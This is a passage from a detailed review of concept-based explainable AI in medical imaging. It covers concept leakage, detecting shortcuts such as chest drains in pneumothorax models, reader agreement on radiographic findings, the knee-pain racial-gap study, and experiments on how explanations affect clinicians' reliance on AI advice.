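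They also propose a direct measure. For one concept, it is

leakage = max(0, [I(predicted concept; diagnosis) − I(true concept; diagnosis)] / H(diagnosis))

where H is the uncertainty about the diagnosis and I is how much of that uncertainty the concept removes. If the true finding removes 40% of the uncertainty and the model's score removes 55%, the leakage is 0.15. The measure tracked the harm done by corrections fairly well on artificial images, with correlations of up to 0.84, but less well on photographs of skin lesions, where the correlation was 0.49.

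This measure would probably not detect that a score for "absent lung markings" relied on chest drains. If radiologists recorded absent markings in every patient with a pneumothorax and in nobody else, the true finding would remove all uncertainty about the diagnosis, and the score could add no information. The leakage would then be zero even if the score depended entirely on drains. Findings and diagnoses match less exactly in real reports, but the closer the match, the less leakage the measure can register from a shortcut.

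A low leakage score can also mean that a model doesn't use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs and reports the lowest leakage for one that predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. That design scored 0.002, while the ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such bypasses as a form of leakage, because information about the diagnosis reaches the final step without passing through the named concepts.

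One remedy for leakage is to reduce each finding to yes or no before calculating the diagnosis. Parisini and colleagues consider models free of leakage if they do this and learn the two steps separately. Mahinpei and colleagues are less optimistic, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal a lot about an image. The remedy also doesn't stop a network from relying on a drain, which can lead it to output "yes" for absent lung markings as easily as a probability of 0.9.

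XpertCausal passes probabilities to its final step, so some leakage is possible. Its 21 fixed links probably keep that step from using much of the leaked information, since each link can only make a finding more likely when a disease is present. The greater danger is that the model predicts a finding from the wrong evidence.

### Whether explanations reveal an unknown shortcut

A hospital could test whether a model relies on drains by collecting examples and calculating a concept vector, but only if it already suspected the problem. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when nobody suspects one.

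They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a shortcut (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to one class of image. For example, they tagged the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images changed its answer to the linked class more than 85% of the time. They then tried heat maps, concept vectors and a method that ranks the training images by their influence on an answer.

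Heat maps and concept vectors could detect a visible tag or stripes if the researchers already knew what to look for, but they were less effective at detecting blur. When the researchers acted as if they didn't know about the shortcut, none of the methods reliably distinguished the networks that relied on it from those that didn't. Heat maps sometimes wrongly indicated that a network relied on the shortcut.

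In a separate experiment, 200 people, some of whom had been warned about possible shortcuts, judged whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. No kind of explanation helped the unwarned participants recognise a defective model. Concept vectors were the only kind that helped those who had been warned, and only when the shortcut was visible. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, but the task wasn't medical. Radiologists might do better with films they understand, though they would still have to think of the right concept to test.

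*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) answered that some explanation methods may be effective for unknown shortcuts, and proposed a way to compare them. A more recent approach tests thousands of concepts, so it does not depend on a good guess. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) start with a list that includes the 20,000 most common English words and some medical terms. A separate vision-language model estimates how strongly each word applies to each image. The researchers use these estimates to find a direction for each word inside the model under study, then calculate how much the model's answer depends on that direction. Because testing so many words could produce many chance findings, they accept a result only if its p-value is below 0.05/20,000, or 0.0000025.

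They tested the method on artificial images where they controlled what the model had learned. In one experiment, a feature made an answer less likely during training but appeared with that answer in the audit images. The method identified the feature's real effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that only looked for correlations between features and answers. This is useful for a hospital because drains and pneumothorax will usually appear together in its films whether or not the model relies on drains.

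The method also failed for concepts of position, such as left and right or top and bottom. It needs access to the model's internal activations, so hospitals can't use it on most commercial systems. The separate model can label images only with concepts it recognises, and a faint texture left by one make of scanner may not correspond to any word on the list. Janizek and colleagues treat the results as hypotheses and check them by editing images. The method is therefore a good way to decide what to test next, but it can't rule out shortcuts in a model.

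The layer a concept vector comes from also affects what it can detect. Pedersen and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which noise spread over the whole image was detectable in a network's early layers, while a shortcut in one place, such as a red square, was detectable only in later ones. A concept vector from an early layer could therefore miss a drain.

### Where the concepts come from and who checks them

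Labelling findings by hand is expensive, so several recent systems get their concepts from other sources. They can therefore cover many more diseases, but this changes what clinicians can reliably infer from a concept's name.

ConceptCLIP takes its concepts from the captions of figures in published papers. Nie, He and colleagues (2025) collected 23 million captioned images from 6.2 million articles for *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training*. They used software to find the medical terms in each caption and link them to the Unified Medical Language System, a database that gives synonyms the same code. They then used a language model to check that each term was central to the caption. During training, ConceptCLIP matches each concept to the image region that fits it best, without anyone having drawn that region.

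This standardises the words very well, but training determines which visual evidence the system links to them. If figures of a pneumothorax often include a drain, the best-matching region for "pneumothorax" could be the drain. SmartX Lab's *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision–Language Pre-training*, which describes the version published in 2026, acknowledges that the system may occasionally focus on artefacts or other misleading patterns. Eight clinicians reviewed the system's heat maps on 92 cases. Their review can identify implausible explanations, but a plausible heat map can still cover two signs at once.

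MedCBR, a system for breast ultrasound and mammography, starts by improving the training labels. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) used images that people had annotated with terms from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for breast imaging. During training, a vision-language model turned these annotations into short reports that followed the BI-RADS guideline. The trained system predicts the BI-RADS concepts and the probability of cancer, and a language model then writes an explanation that refers to both and to the guideline.

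However, MedCBR calculates the probability of cancer directly from the image features rather than from the concepts. If a radiologist changed "spiculated margin" to "smooth margin", the language model might write a different explanation, but the probability would stay the same. The explanation can therefore follow the guideline perfectly without describing how the system reached its answer. The researchers also tested a version that calculates the probability from the concepts. Its AUROC was 92.0% on ultrasound and 83.1% on mammograms, compared with 94.2% and 84.0% for MedCBR. Many hospitals might accept that loss so that radiologists could change the probability by correcting the findings.

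MedConcept works in the opposite direction, finding patterns in a trained model and then naming them. *MEDCONCEPT* (Haque, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a model for abdominal CT scans. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active for any one scan. Each feature gets the closest name, even if it fits poorly, from a vocabulary that the researchers took from the Unified Medical Language System and expanded with ChatGPT.

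Another AI model, MedGemma, then compares the named concepts with the radiologist's report. In one dataset, the report supported about 30 to 35% of the 25 most active concepts in a typical scan. In the other, it supported under 10%, and MedGemma classified more than 80% as contradicted or unsupported. Some of these concepts may have been correct, because radiologists often leave normal or minor findings out of their reports. Even so, a clinician couldn't rely on a list of mostly unsupported concepts. Haque and colleagues leave validation by clinicians to future work.

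| System | Source of the concepts | Does the diagnosis depend on them? | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal | Phrases in reports, chosen by a radiologist | Yes | Comparison with the reports |
| ConceptCLIP | Captions of published figures | Only if developers add a bottleneck | Benchmarks, and eight clinicians who reviewed 92 cases |
| MedCBR | Human annotations in BI-RADS terms | No | Comparison with the annotations, and a scoring guide designed by a radiologist |
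| MedConcept | Features of a trained model, named by software | It makes no diagnosis | Another AI model's reading of the reports |

XpertCausal offers the clearest route from findings to diagnosis, and MedCBR has the most carefully labelled findings. A system could combine the two, but it would still need a test of what produces each finding, because comparing a predicted finding with a report or an annotation measures only whether they match.

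### What a test of agreement in evidence would require

Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, formally define agreement in reasoning. They look for the smallest sets of facts about a patient that guarantee the model's answer, whatever the other facts are. Clinicians specify a combination of signs sufficient for a diagnosis. The model is aligned with them on a case if it gives the right diagnosis and each of those sets includes the clinicians' signs.

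A model might report a pneumothorax if it detects a drain, or if it detects both a lung edge and an absence of lung markings beyond it. For a treated patient with all three signs, the model's answer is correct, but the drain alone is enough to produce that answer, so Sonna and Grastien would call the reasoning misaligned. For an untreated patient with only the lung edge and absent markings, the answer is correct and the reasoning is aligned.

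The definition may be too strict for radiology, where more than one set of signs can justify a diagnosis. When a patient is lying down, for instance, an unusually deep angle beside the diaphragm can indicate a pneumothorax even if no lung edge is visible. A model that recognised this sign would fail the test unless clinicians had listed it as an alternative. The method also works with yes-or-no facts, such as symptoms in a medical record. It could therefore check how a bottleneck model gets from the findings to the diagnosis, but not how it gets from the pixels to the findings.

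A test for images would therefore have to examine the score for each finding before the model combines it with others. Radiologists would first agree on which signs justify the finding and mark them on a set of films, without seeing the model's output. The testers would then need films in which those signs and the likely shortcuts don't appear together. For absent lung markings, they would need films showing a collapsed lung with no drain, a fully expanded lung with a drain, and a skin fold. Where real examples are scarce, the testers could edit films, if radiologists confirmed that the edits had added or removed only the intended sign.

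The table gives invented average scores for "absent lung markings" in four versions of the same films.

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Expanded lung | 0.60 | 0.08 |

The collapse raises the score by 0.32 when there is a drain and by 0.47 when there isn't, an average of about 0.40. The drain raises it by 0.37 when the lung is collapsed and by 0.52 when it isn't, an average of about 0.45. The network therefore uses the right evidence, the collapse, but gives slightly more weight to the drain. With a cut-off of 0.6, it would report absent markings in a treated patient whose lung had re-expanded, and would fail to report them in an untreated patient who had a collapsed lung and needed a decision.

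The testers should also correct the finding by hand and check that the diagnosis changes as it should. XpertCausal would probably pass this part of the test because of its design, and MedCBR would fail it. The testers could then screen thousands of concepts, as Janizek and colleagues do, to look for shortcuts that nobody has suggested, and repeat the whole test at other hospitals.

Every model will be influenced to some degree by things other than the accepted signs, so the testers need to decide in advance how much influence a drain may have. A reasonable limit would be an effect too small to move a patient's estimated probability across the threshold at which he would choose a scan or a procedure. The testers also need several radiologists to mark the films, because with only one, a model could fail for using a sign that most of her colleagues accept.

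## Whether clinicians' own concepts are the right standard

Radiologists reading the same films don't always mark the same signs, so anyone who wants a model to agree with clinicians has to decide which clinicians. Professional societies have tried to reduce these differences by defining terms. The Fleischner Society, an international group of chest imaging specialists, has published glossaries since 1984. The 2024 glossary, *Fleischner Society* (Bankier, MacMahon and colleagues), replaced the previous one because new terms had appeared and doctors had begun to use some old ones inconsistently. It standardises the names of findings on chest X-rays and CT scans, especially names that people use vaguely, and illustrates the findings with images. BI-RADS similarly standardises terms for breast imaging.

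Health Imaging reports that the glossary's definitions were offered as "a consensus proposal rather than strict rules". Definitions help readers agree on words, and example images help them agree on evidence. But two careful readers can know the same definition and still disagree about whether a faint shadow meets it.

### How often readers agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for the matches that chance would produce:

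κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. *Assessment of non-tuberculosis abnormalities on digital chest x-rays with high CAD4TB scores* (2023) shows why correcting for chance matters. Two readers looked for problems other than tuberculosis on films from Zambia and South Africa. They agreed about the mediastinum, the space between the lungs, on 96.6% of the films. But abnormalities there were so rare that chance would have produced 95.2% agreement, and kappa was only about 0.3. They agreed about the heart on only 83.4% of the films, but chance would have produced 75.4%, so kappa was slightly higher.

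By a common convention, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.4 is fair agreement, 0.41 to 0.6 moderate and 0.61 to 0.8 substantial. Kappa depends on how common a finding is, so comparisons between studies are rough.

The table draws on four studies. *Semantic CT features and differentiation model* (2026) covers lung lesions in people who had already had cancer. *Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting* (2026) compares readings of 240 films. *Pediatric chest radiograph interpretation in a real-life setting* (2024) compares radiologists with emergency paediatricians on 1,373 films. In *Early chest x-ray severity assessed by the MBrixia score* (2026), three radiologists scored 85 films of patients with COVID-19.

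| What the readers judged | Image | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Cavity in a lesion | CT | 0.89 |
| Any abnormality of the lung tissue | Chest X-ray | 0.70 |
| Spiculation (a spiky edge, which suggests cancer) | CT | 0.51 |
| Overall interpretation, children | Chest X-ray | 0.51 |
| Severity of COVID-19 pneumonia | Chest X-ray | 0.48 |
| Cavities | Chest X-ray | 0.31 |
| Lobulation (a bumpy edge) | CT | 0.27 |
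| Vessel feeding the lesion | CT | 0.22 |

Readers' agreement about cavities was almost perfect on CT but only fair on chest X-rays. Part of the reason may be that the X-ray readers had more answers to choose from, including "possible". Still, any claim about how well clinicians agree on a concept should specify the type of image. Radiologists and clinicians agreed well about pneumothorax, which is reassuring in the case of the man with the collapsed lung.

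Some of these disagreements affect treatment, not just wording. When the researchers regrouped the children's films by whether the reading called for antibiotics, kappa between the paediatricians and radiologists stayed at 0.51. It was 0.39 for films taken after midnight, although that drop could be due to chance.

These figures also limit how closely we can expect a model to agree with an expert. A model that matched one expert on spiculation with a kappa of 0.5 would do about as well as another expert, even though the figure sounds mediocre. A developer who raised it much higher might be teaching the model that one expert's habits. The same risk applies to XpertCausal, which relies on a single radiologist's table.

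A panel is better, but its consensus can hide disagreement. In *Frequency of imaging phenotypes of pulmonary interstitial fibrosis* (2025), four readers classified the pattern of lung scarring in 396 cases. The researchers report a consensus in 94.4% of cases, but all four readers agreed in only 59%, and the consensus includes 36 cases in which they split two against two. A model trained on the consensus would learn from those 36 cases as if the readers had agreed. Developers could instead keep all four votes and train the model to predict how experts' votes would split.

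### Labels taken from reports

Most large collections, like ChestX-ray14, take their labels from radiologists' reports, not from a fresh reading of the images. Developers call these labels the "ground truth", but a report can differ from the film. A radiologist may write only "no change since yesterday" about a pneumothorax that is already known, or mention one that showed on a CT scan but doesn't show on the film. She may also call a shadow pneumonia because the patient has a fever, which is sensible medicine, but a model can't learn this from the pixels.

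Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 films show a pneumothorax. For 15 of those, the radiologist reports only that nothing has changed, so the software labels them negative. For another 15 films that show no pneumothorax, the radiologist mentions one seen on a CT scan, so the software labels them positive. Scored against these labels, a reader who judged every film correctly would have a sensitivity of 85% and 15 false alarms, while a model that reproduced every label would get a perfect score despite missing 15 visible pneumothoraces.

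Training on such labels can also reward shortcuts. If most "no change" reports are for bedside films, a model can match the labels better by responding to signs of a bedside film.

Radiologists can reread the test films without seeing the reports, but some films don't show enough to settle the diagnosis. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), a radiologist labelling chest X-rays noted that the diagnosis for one film would depend heavily on whether the beam had passed from front to back or back to front. The accurate label for such a film is "uncertain", and finding out more requires another test.

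### Pain that the standard grade misses

Radiologists could agree perfectly on how to grade a knee X-ray even if the grade leaves out something important. They grade osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grade may not reflect some of the damage inside the knee.

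In 2021, Emma Pierson, Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues tested the second explanation by training a network to predict the patient's own pain score from the X-ray. They used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the American research programme that also supplied the knee images for Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models. Pierson's team trained the network on 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others.

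Black patients' pain was on average 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. The researchers then used regression to compare patients with the same severity, measured first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's prediction.

| Severity measure | Racial gap that remained | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
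| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network also explained more of the gaps in pain by income (32%, against 16% for the grade) and by education (30% against 8%). Neither measure predicted an individual's pain well. The network explained 16% of the variation between patients, and the grade 10%.

Because surgeons consider the grade, the difference could affect who gets a knee replacement. Pierson and her colleagues simulated a rule that required severe pain and severe osteoarthritis. When they replaced the grade with the network's measure, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. They call this analysis speculative because they didn't observe how surgeons decide. Nobody has shown that the additional patients would benefit from surgery.

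*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022) singles out this work because it aimed to remedy a health disparity. The work's results are also a serious objection to using clinicians' concepts as the standard, because a model that reproduced the radiologists' grade perfectly would have explained only 9% of the gap. Requiring agreement first could therefore make the software miss findings related to the pain that brought these patients to the clinic.

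However, Pierson and her colleagues didn't discard the radiologists' concepts. They trained the network to predict 19 radiographic features, including the grade, along with the pain:

loss = (pain − predicted pain)² + λ × Σ(feature − predicted feature)²

Here λ sets the weight given to the features. Including them encouraged the network to learn medically meaningful patterns, but unlike a bottleneck model, the network could also use anything else in the image to predict pain.

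### Beer and beans in the same knees

Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health later trained networks on knee X-rays from the same research programme to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, habits that knees can't show. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from 4,789 patients at five sites (Witherspoon, 2025, *Beer, beans, and medicine*). The networks predicted avoidance of refried beans with an AUROC of 0.63 and avoidance of beer with an AUROC of 0.73.

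The second figure isn't far below the AUROC of 0.78 that Byrum (2023), also at Dartmouth, reported for predicting extreme knee pain from a single X-ray view. The two tests may have used different patients, but an AUROC in this range doesn't show that the network has detected something in the joint.

Beer drinking probably varies with sex, age, race and region, and X-rays carry information about such things. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, had already found that a network could identify the clinical centre from a knee X-ray more than 95% of the time. ZME Science reports that the later networks identified patients' race correctly in 92.1% of cases. In Pierson's data, guessing that nobody was Black would be right about 83% of the time. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t*,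 when the researchers stopped a network from learning one such pattern, it learned another it had previously ignored.

Asking patients about their pain therefore determines which answer counts as correct, but a network can still reach that answer through a shortcut. Pain also varies with weight, income, race and perhaps the clinic, so a network that detected these could predict pain without detecting its source.

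Pierson and her colleagues had anticipated much of this. Their network still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education, and after they adjusted for site, age, sex, weight and drinking habits. When they trained it on four sites and tested it on the fifth, it explained an average of 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. The 31% is lower than the earlier 43%, but a shortcut specific to one site can't explain it.

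These checks don't settle how much of the 43% reflects damage in the knee. In a regression like theirs,

remaining gap = original gap − slope × difference in average prediction

where the slope is how much reported pain rises with predicted pain among patients of the same race. For example, if the network predicted 5 points more pain for Black patients on average and the slope was 0.9, the remaining gap would be 10.6 − 4.5 = 6.1 points. The result would be the same if part of that 5-point difference came from features that reveal race, because the network had learned during training that Black patients report more pain.

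In another experiment, the researchers retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not link race to pain. That version explained about a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse groups explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. The researchers conclude that diverse training data helped the network learn. They may be right, but the extra share could also come partly from features that reveal race. A fifth is therefore the safer estimate of what the grade misses.

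### Telling a new sign from a confounder

Comparing a person's two knees would be more convincing. The person's race, income, diet, clinic and X-ray machine are the same for both knees, so none of these can explain why one hurts more. Suppose 1,000 people each have one painful knee. If the network relies only on such shared facts, it should predict more pain in the painful knee about 500 times. If it does so 650 times, it is probably responding to something in the knee. Researchers would then have to check whether that feature is more common in Black patients.

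They could also hide the joint in the image and test the network again. If it predicted pain equally well from the rest of the image, its evidence would be outside the joint. But *Mask of Truth* warns, based on tests with eye photographs, that a model can focus on the correct region without using the correct feature.

Someone should eventually be able to describe the sign. Pierson and her colleagues couldn't say which features of the knee their network used, and the known radiographic features explained only 73% of the variation in its predictions. If radiologists learned to find the new sign on films from other hospitals, and MRI showed damage at that spot, there would be good reason to adopt the sign as a clinical concept. A trial could then test whether treating the damage relieves the pain.

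Pierson's conclusion also needs to be tested on other patients. Chavoshi (2025) trained several models on knee X-rays from 17,157 patients in a separate collection, and their predictions missed the patient's pain score by about 2 points out of 10 on average. That error measures accuracy, but to support Pierson's conclusion, the predictions would also have to explain more of the racial gap than the grade does.

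### Building in what clinicians expect

Sometimes clinicians are right and a model learns the wrong pattern from its data. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, using registry records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to predict whether each man would be alive ten years after treatment. Some of the patterns the models learned made no clinical sense. For example, predicted survival improved at certain points as the cancer's stage got worse. The records contain no images, so the results apply to imaging only by analogy.

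The researchers surveyed five clinicians and, after further discussion, identified nine features, including age and stage, for which an increase should never raise predicted survival. They then trained one model with these constraints and one without. The constraints improved accuracy with only 100 or 200 training patients but made no difference with larger groups, and both models had an AUROC of 0.77 with the full training data. When the researchers reversed the constraints, accuracy fell at every training set size.

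So a developer can sometimes make a model fit clinical knowledge without making it less accurate, and an accuracy test won't show which model fits it. But the clinicians supplied fairly safe knowledge, that older men and men with more advanced cancer don't live longer. A rule that knee pain must follow the radiologists' grade would have been much riskier.

Six clinicians then compared pairs of models, each trained on 400 patients. For each of 216 patients, one clinician saw a chart for each model showing which facts had most affected its prediction, and chose the one they thought was better. The clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), about what guessing would produce.

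Clinicians chose the constrained model more often when the two models' explanations differed more. Vallon and colleagues interpret this as early evidence that clinicians can detect the better-aligned model, which seems generous. In their regression, each extra unit of difference raised the odds of choosing the constrained model by about 34%. Starting from 47.7% at the average difference, the rate would be roughly 62% if the difference were two units larger and 34% if it were two units smaller. But clinicians who couldn't tell similar models apart should choose the constrained one half the time rather than 34%, so the fitted trend may not describe their judgement very well. A clinician's approval of an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model reasons as she does.

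### When the clinician and the software disagree

If neither side is always right, a hospital needs a way to handle disagreements. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) criticise three general policies for clinicians: deferring to the software, overruling it, and asking another doctor.

In their example, a 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. Hypothetical software recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but Dr Parker, who knows from talking to him that he fears another bleed, prefers to monitor him. Deferring to the software would ignore what she has learned from him, while automatically overruling it would discard whatever it detected. Consulting a second doctor would take time, and that doctor might propose a third treatment.

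Pozzi and colleagues recommend first finding out why the clinician and the software disagree. The cause may be different evidence, different weighting of the same evidence, or different values. Dr Parker might reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners. This is reasonable if a short course suits a small clot in someone who bleeds easily, but a compromise isn't better just because it lies between two recommendations.

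They also reject the assumption that agreement is unproblematic. When a clinician and a model make the same mistake, their agreement can make her more confident in it, which other researchers call "false confirmation". How informative agreement is depends on whether the two make separate mistakes. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, they are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If the model has learned to copy the clinician exactly, including her errors, they are right only 80% of the time when they agree. Matching a model closely to one clinician's concepts therefore makes it less useful as a check on her.

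Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol could suit every disagreement. This is probably true, but they criticise existing guidelines for not specifying when to overrule software, and their own advice also leaves much to the clinician's judgement. A hospital could at least require clinicians to record what each disagreement was about, and later check whether the clinician or the software was correct.

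Suppose the software gives a 90% probability of pneumothorax, but the clinician sees a skin fold. The disagreement is about the evidence, and since her patient is stable, she has time to take another film. Suppose instead that both estimate the probability at 10%, which is below the software's built-in cut-off for recommending a CT scan. She should then ask the patient how much risk of a missed pneumothorax he would accept, and she may not need another film.

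## Whether agreement on findings improves decisions with patients

Finding out why the software and the clinician disagree helps the man with the collapsed lung only if it changes what happens to him. On the view that concepts come first, an explanation has to show which evidence the software used, and the clinician has to notice when that evidence is bad. She has to give her patient better information as a result, and it has to lead him to a choice that suits him better.

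Fewer patients can benefit after each step in this chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients. Its explanations reveal the bad evidence in 60 of those cases, clinicians notice it in 30, and they explain the corrected finding clearly to 24 patients. For 18 of the 24, the correction doesn't move the probability across their threshold, so they choose as they would have anyway. Only 6 of the 1,000 patients make a better choice.

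### Whether explanations show the model's evidence

Two concept-based methods can produce conflicting explanations of the same model. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (2025) describes a model that sorts endoscopy images into normal and abnormal. Heat maps for the concept "instrument" indicated that the model treated instruments as a sign of a normal image, but concept vectors indicated that instruments had no significant effect on whether it classified an image as normal.

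To settle the matter, the researchers pasted insertion tubes into images that had none. The model's accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3% to 78.3%, while its accuracy on normal images rose slightly, from 94.9% to 96.7%. The model did rely on instruments, which the concept vectors had not revealed. A clinician who saw only the concept vectors would have been falsely reassured at the first step.

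### Whether clinicians notice bad evidence

Clinicians can see bad evidence for a piece of advice and still follow the advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions and chest radiographs of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

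Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, but this could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for their effect runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 better.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heat map highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. A clinician who sees highlighted collar bones has to work out that the model is responding to age. The words "low bone density" might have made this more obvious, so the experiment is stronger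 evidence against heat maps than against explanations that name a concept.

In the same study, when clinicians saw no explanations, they were 14.2 percentage points more accurate with the standard model than with the biased one. Adding heat maps to the biased model raised their accuracy by only 2.3 points. If a hospital learns that its software relies on age or chest drains, replacing the software should therefore help clinicians much more than showing them what it relies on. The researchers made the bias severe, so many real faults would reduce accuracy less. A supporter of tested accuracy could also reply that testing on suitable patients would have exposed the biased model without heat maps.

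Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation in 2022, with 132 radiologists and 88 internal or emergency physicians. Each physician read eight chest radiographs, saw advice that supposedly came from an AI tool, and accepted, changed or rejected it. The advice was right for six radiographs and wrong for two. One group saw boxes around the important areas, and the other saw a typical radiograph of the disease named in the advice. Three radiologists had prepared these explanations by hand, so the experiment tested how physicians react to explanations, not whether explanations accurately reflect how a model works.

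When the advice was correct, physicians reached the right diagnosis in 92.8% of readings with boxes and 85.3% with typical films. When it was wrong, they did so in 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with typical films, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes were right in 76% of all their readings, about as often as the tool's advice, which was right three times in four.

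Two of the eight films showed a pneumothorax. When the advice named it, 297 of 313 readings (95%) were correct. When the advice named pneumonia instead, 26 of 115 (23%) were correct, even though every physician had opened the film before seeing the advice. Nobody measured how often these physicians would have found the pneumothorax unaided, but it seems unlikely that they would have missed it three times in four. For the man with the collapsed lung, this result is more worrying than any difference between boxes and typical films.

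Named concepts helped people catch a model's errors in an experiment outside medicine. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) had 363 members of the public classify emails as legitimate or fraudulent. Some had help from a bottleneck model that used six concepts, such as "time pressure". The model classified eight of every ten emails correctly. When it was wrong, participants who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047).

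The table brings the three experiments together. The two approximate figures are calculated from the participants' overall accuracy.

| Readers and explanation | Accuracy with standard or correct advice | Accuracy with biased or wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, no explanation | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Hospital clinicians, heat map | 77.4% | 63.9% |
| Physicians, typical film | 85.3% | 26.1% |
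| Physicians, box | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Public, answer only | about 87% | 55% |
| Public, answer and concepts | about 87% | 68% |

The rows for the public fit the concepts-first view best, because the concepts helped where the model was wrong and did no harm where it was right. The overall gain was still small, since a 13-point improvement on a fifth of the emails adds only 2.6 points. Overall accuracy was 83% with concepts and 81% without, which isn't a significant difference.

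In a second study, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that concepts help only when the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and people change them to see what happens. If this is also true in radiology, a concept such as a cavity might help on CT, where readers nearly always agree about it, but do little on a chest radiograph, where they often disagree.

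In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested a concept-based system on real medical images. They asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 magnified photographs. The dermatologists first saw only the AI's diagnosis, then went through the photographs again with explanations that named the features dermatologists look for and marked where they were. The average of their sensitivity and specificity rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same. Everyone saw the explanations second, so part of the gain may come from having another look.

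Other explanations have added less. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rates only eight of its 51 studies at low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate when they read brain MRI scans alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had affected the prediction. The last increase wasn't statistically significant.

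The form of a written explanation also affects diagnostic accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 physicians to diagnose radiology cases without AI or with one of three kinds of language-model advice: a standard answer, a list of possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that the physicians did best with step-by-step reasoning. The list made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors routinely think in such lists. Evidently, bad advice can be more persuasive when its format resembles clinical reasoning.

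### Whether trust follows accuracy

Accuracy, trust and reliance on wrong advice didn't rise and fall together in these studies. Prinster and his colleagues measured trust by how quickly physicians agreed with the tool's advice. Boxes made physicians agree faster, whether the advice was right or wrong. Yet physicians in the two groups rated the advice as about equally useful and were about equally confident in their own diagnoses, so they probably didn't notice that the boxes affected them.

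Displaying a diagnostic tool's confidence can do more harm than displaying an explanation. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested several versions of a breast cancer tool on 28 health professionals. When the tool displayed high confidence, the professionals trusted it more, relied on it too much and became less accurate. When it displayed low confidence, they agreed with it less and took longer. This caution could protect patients if the tool displayed low confidence in the cases where it was wrong, which depends on its calibration.

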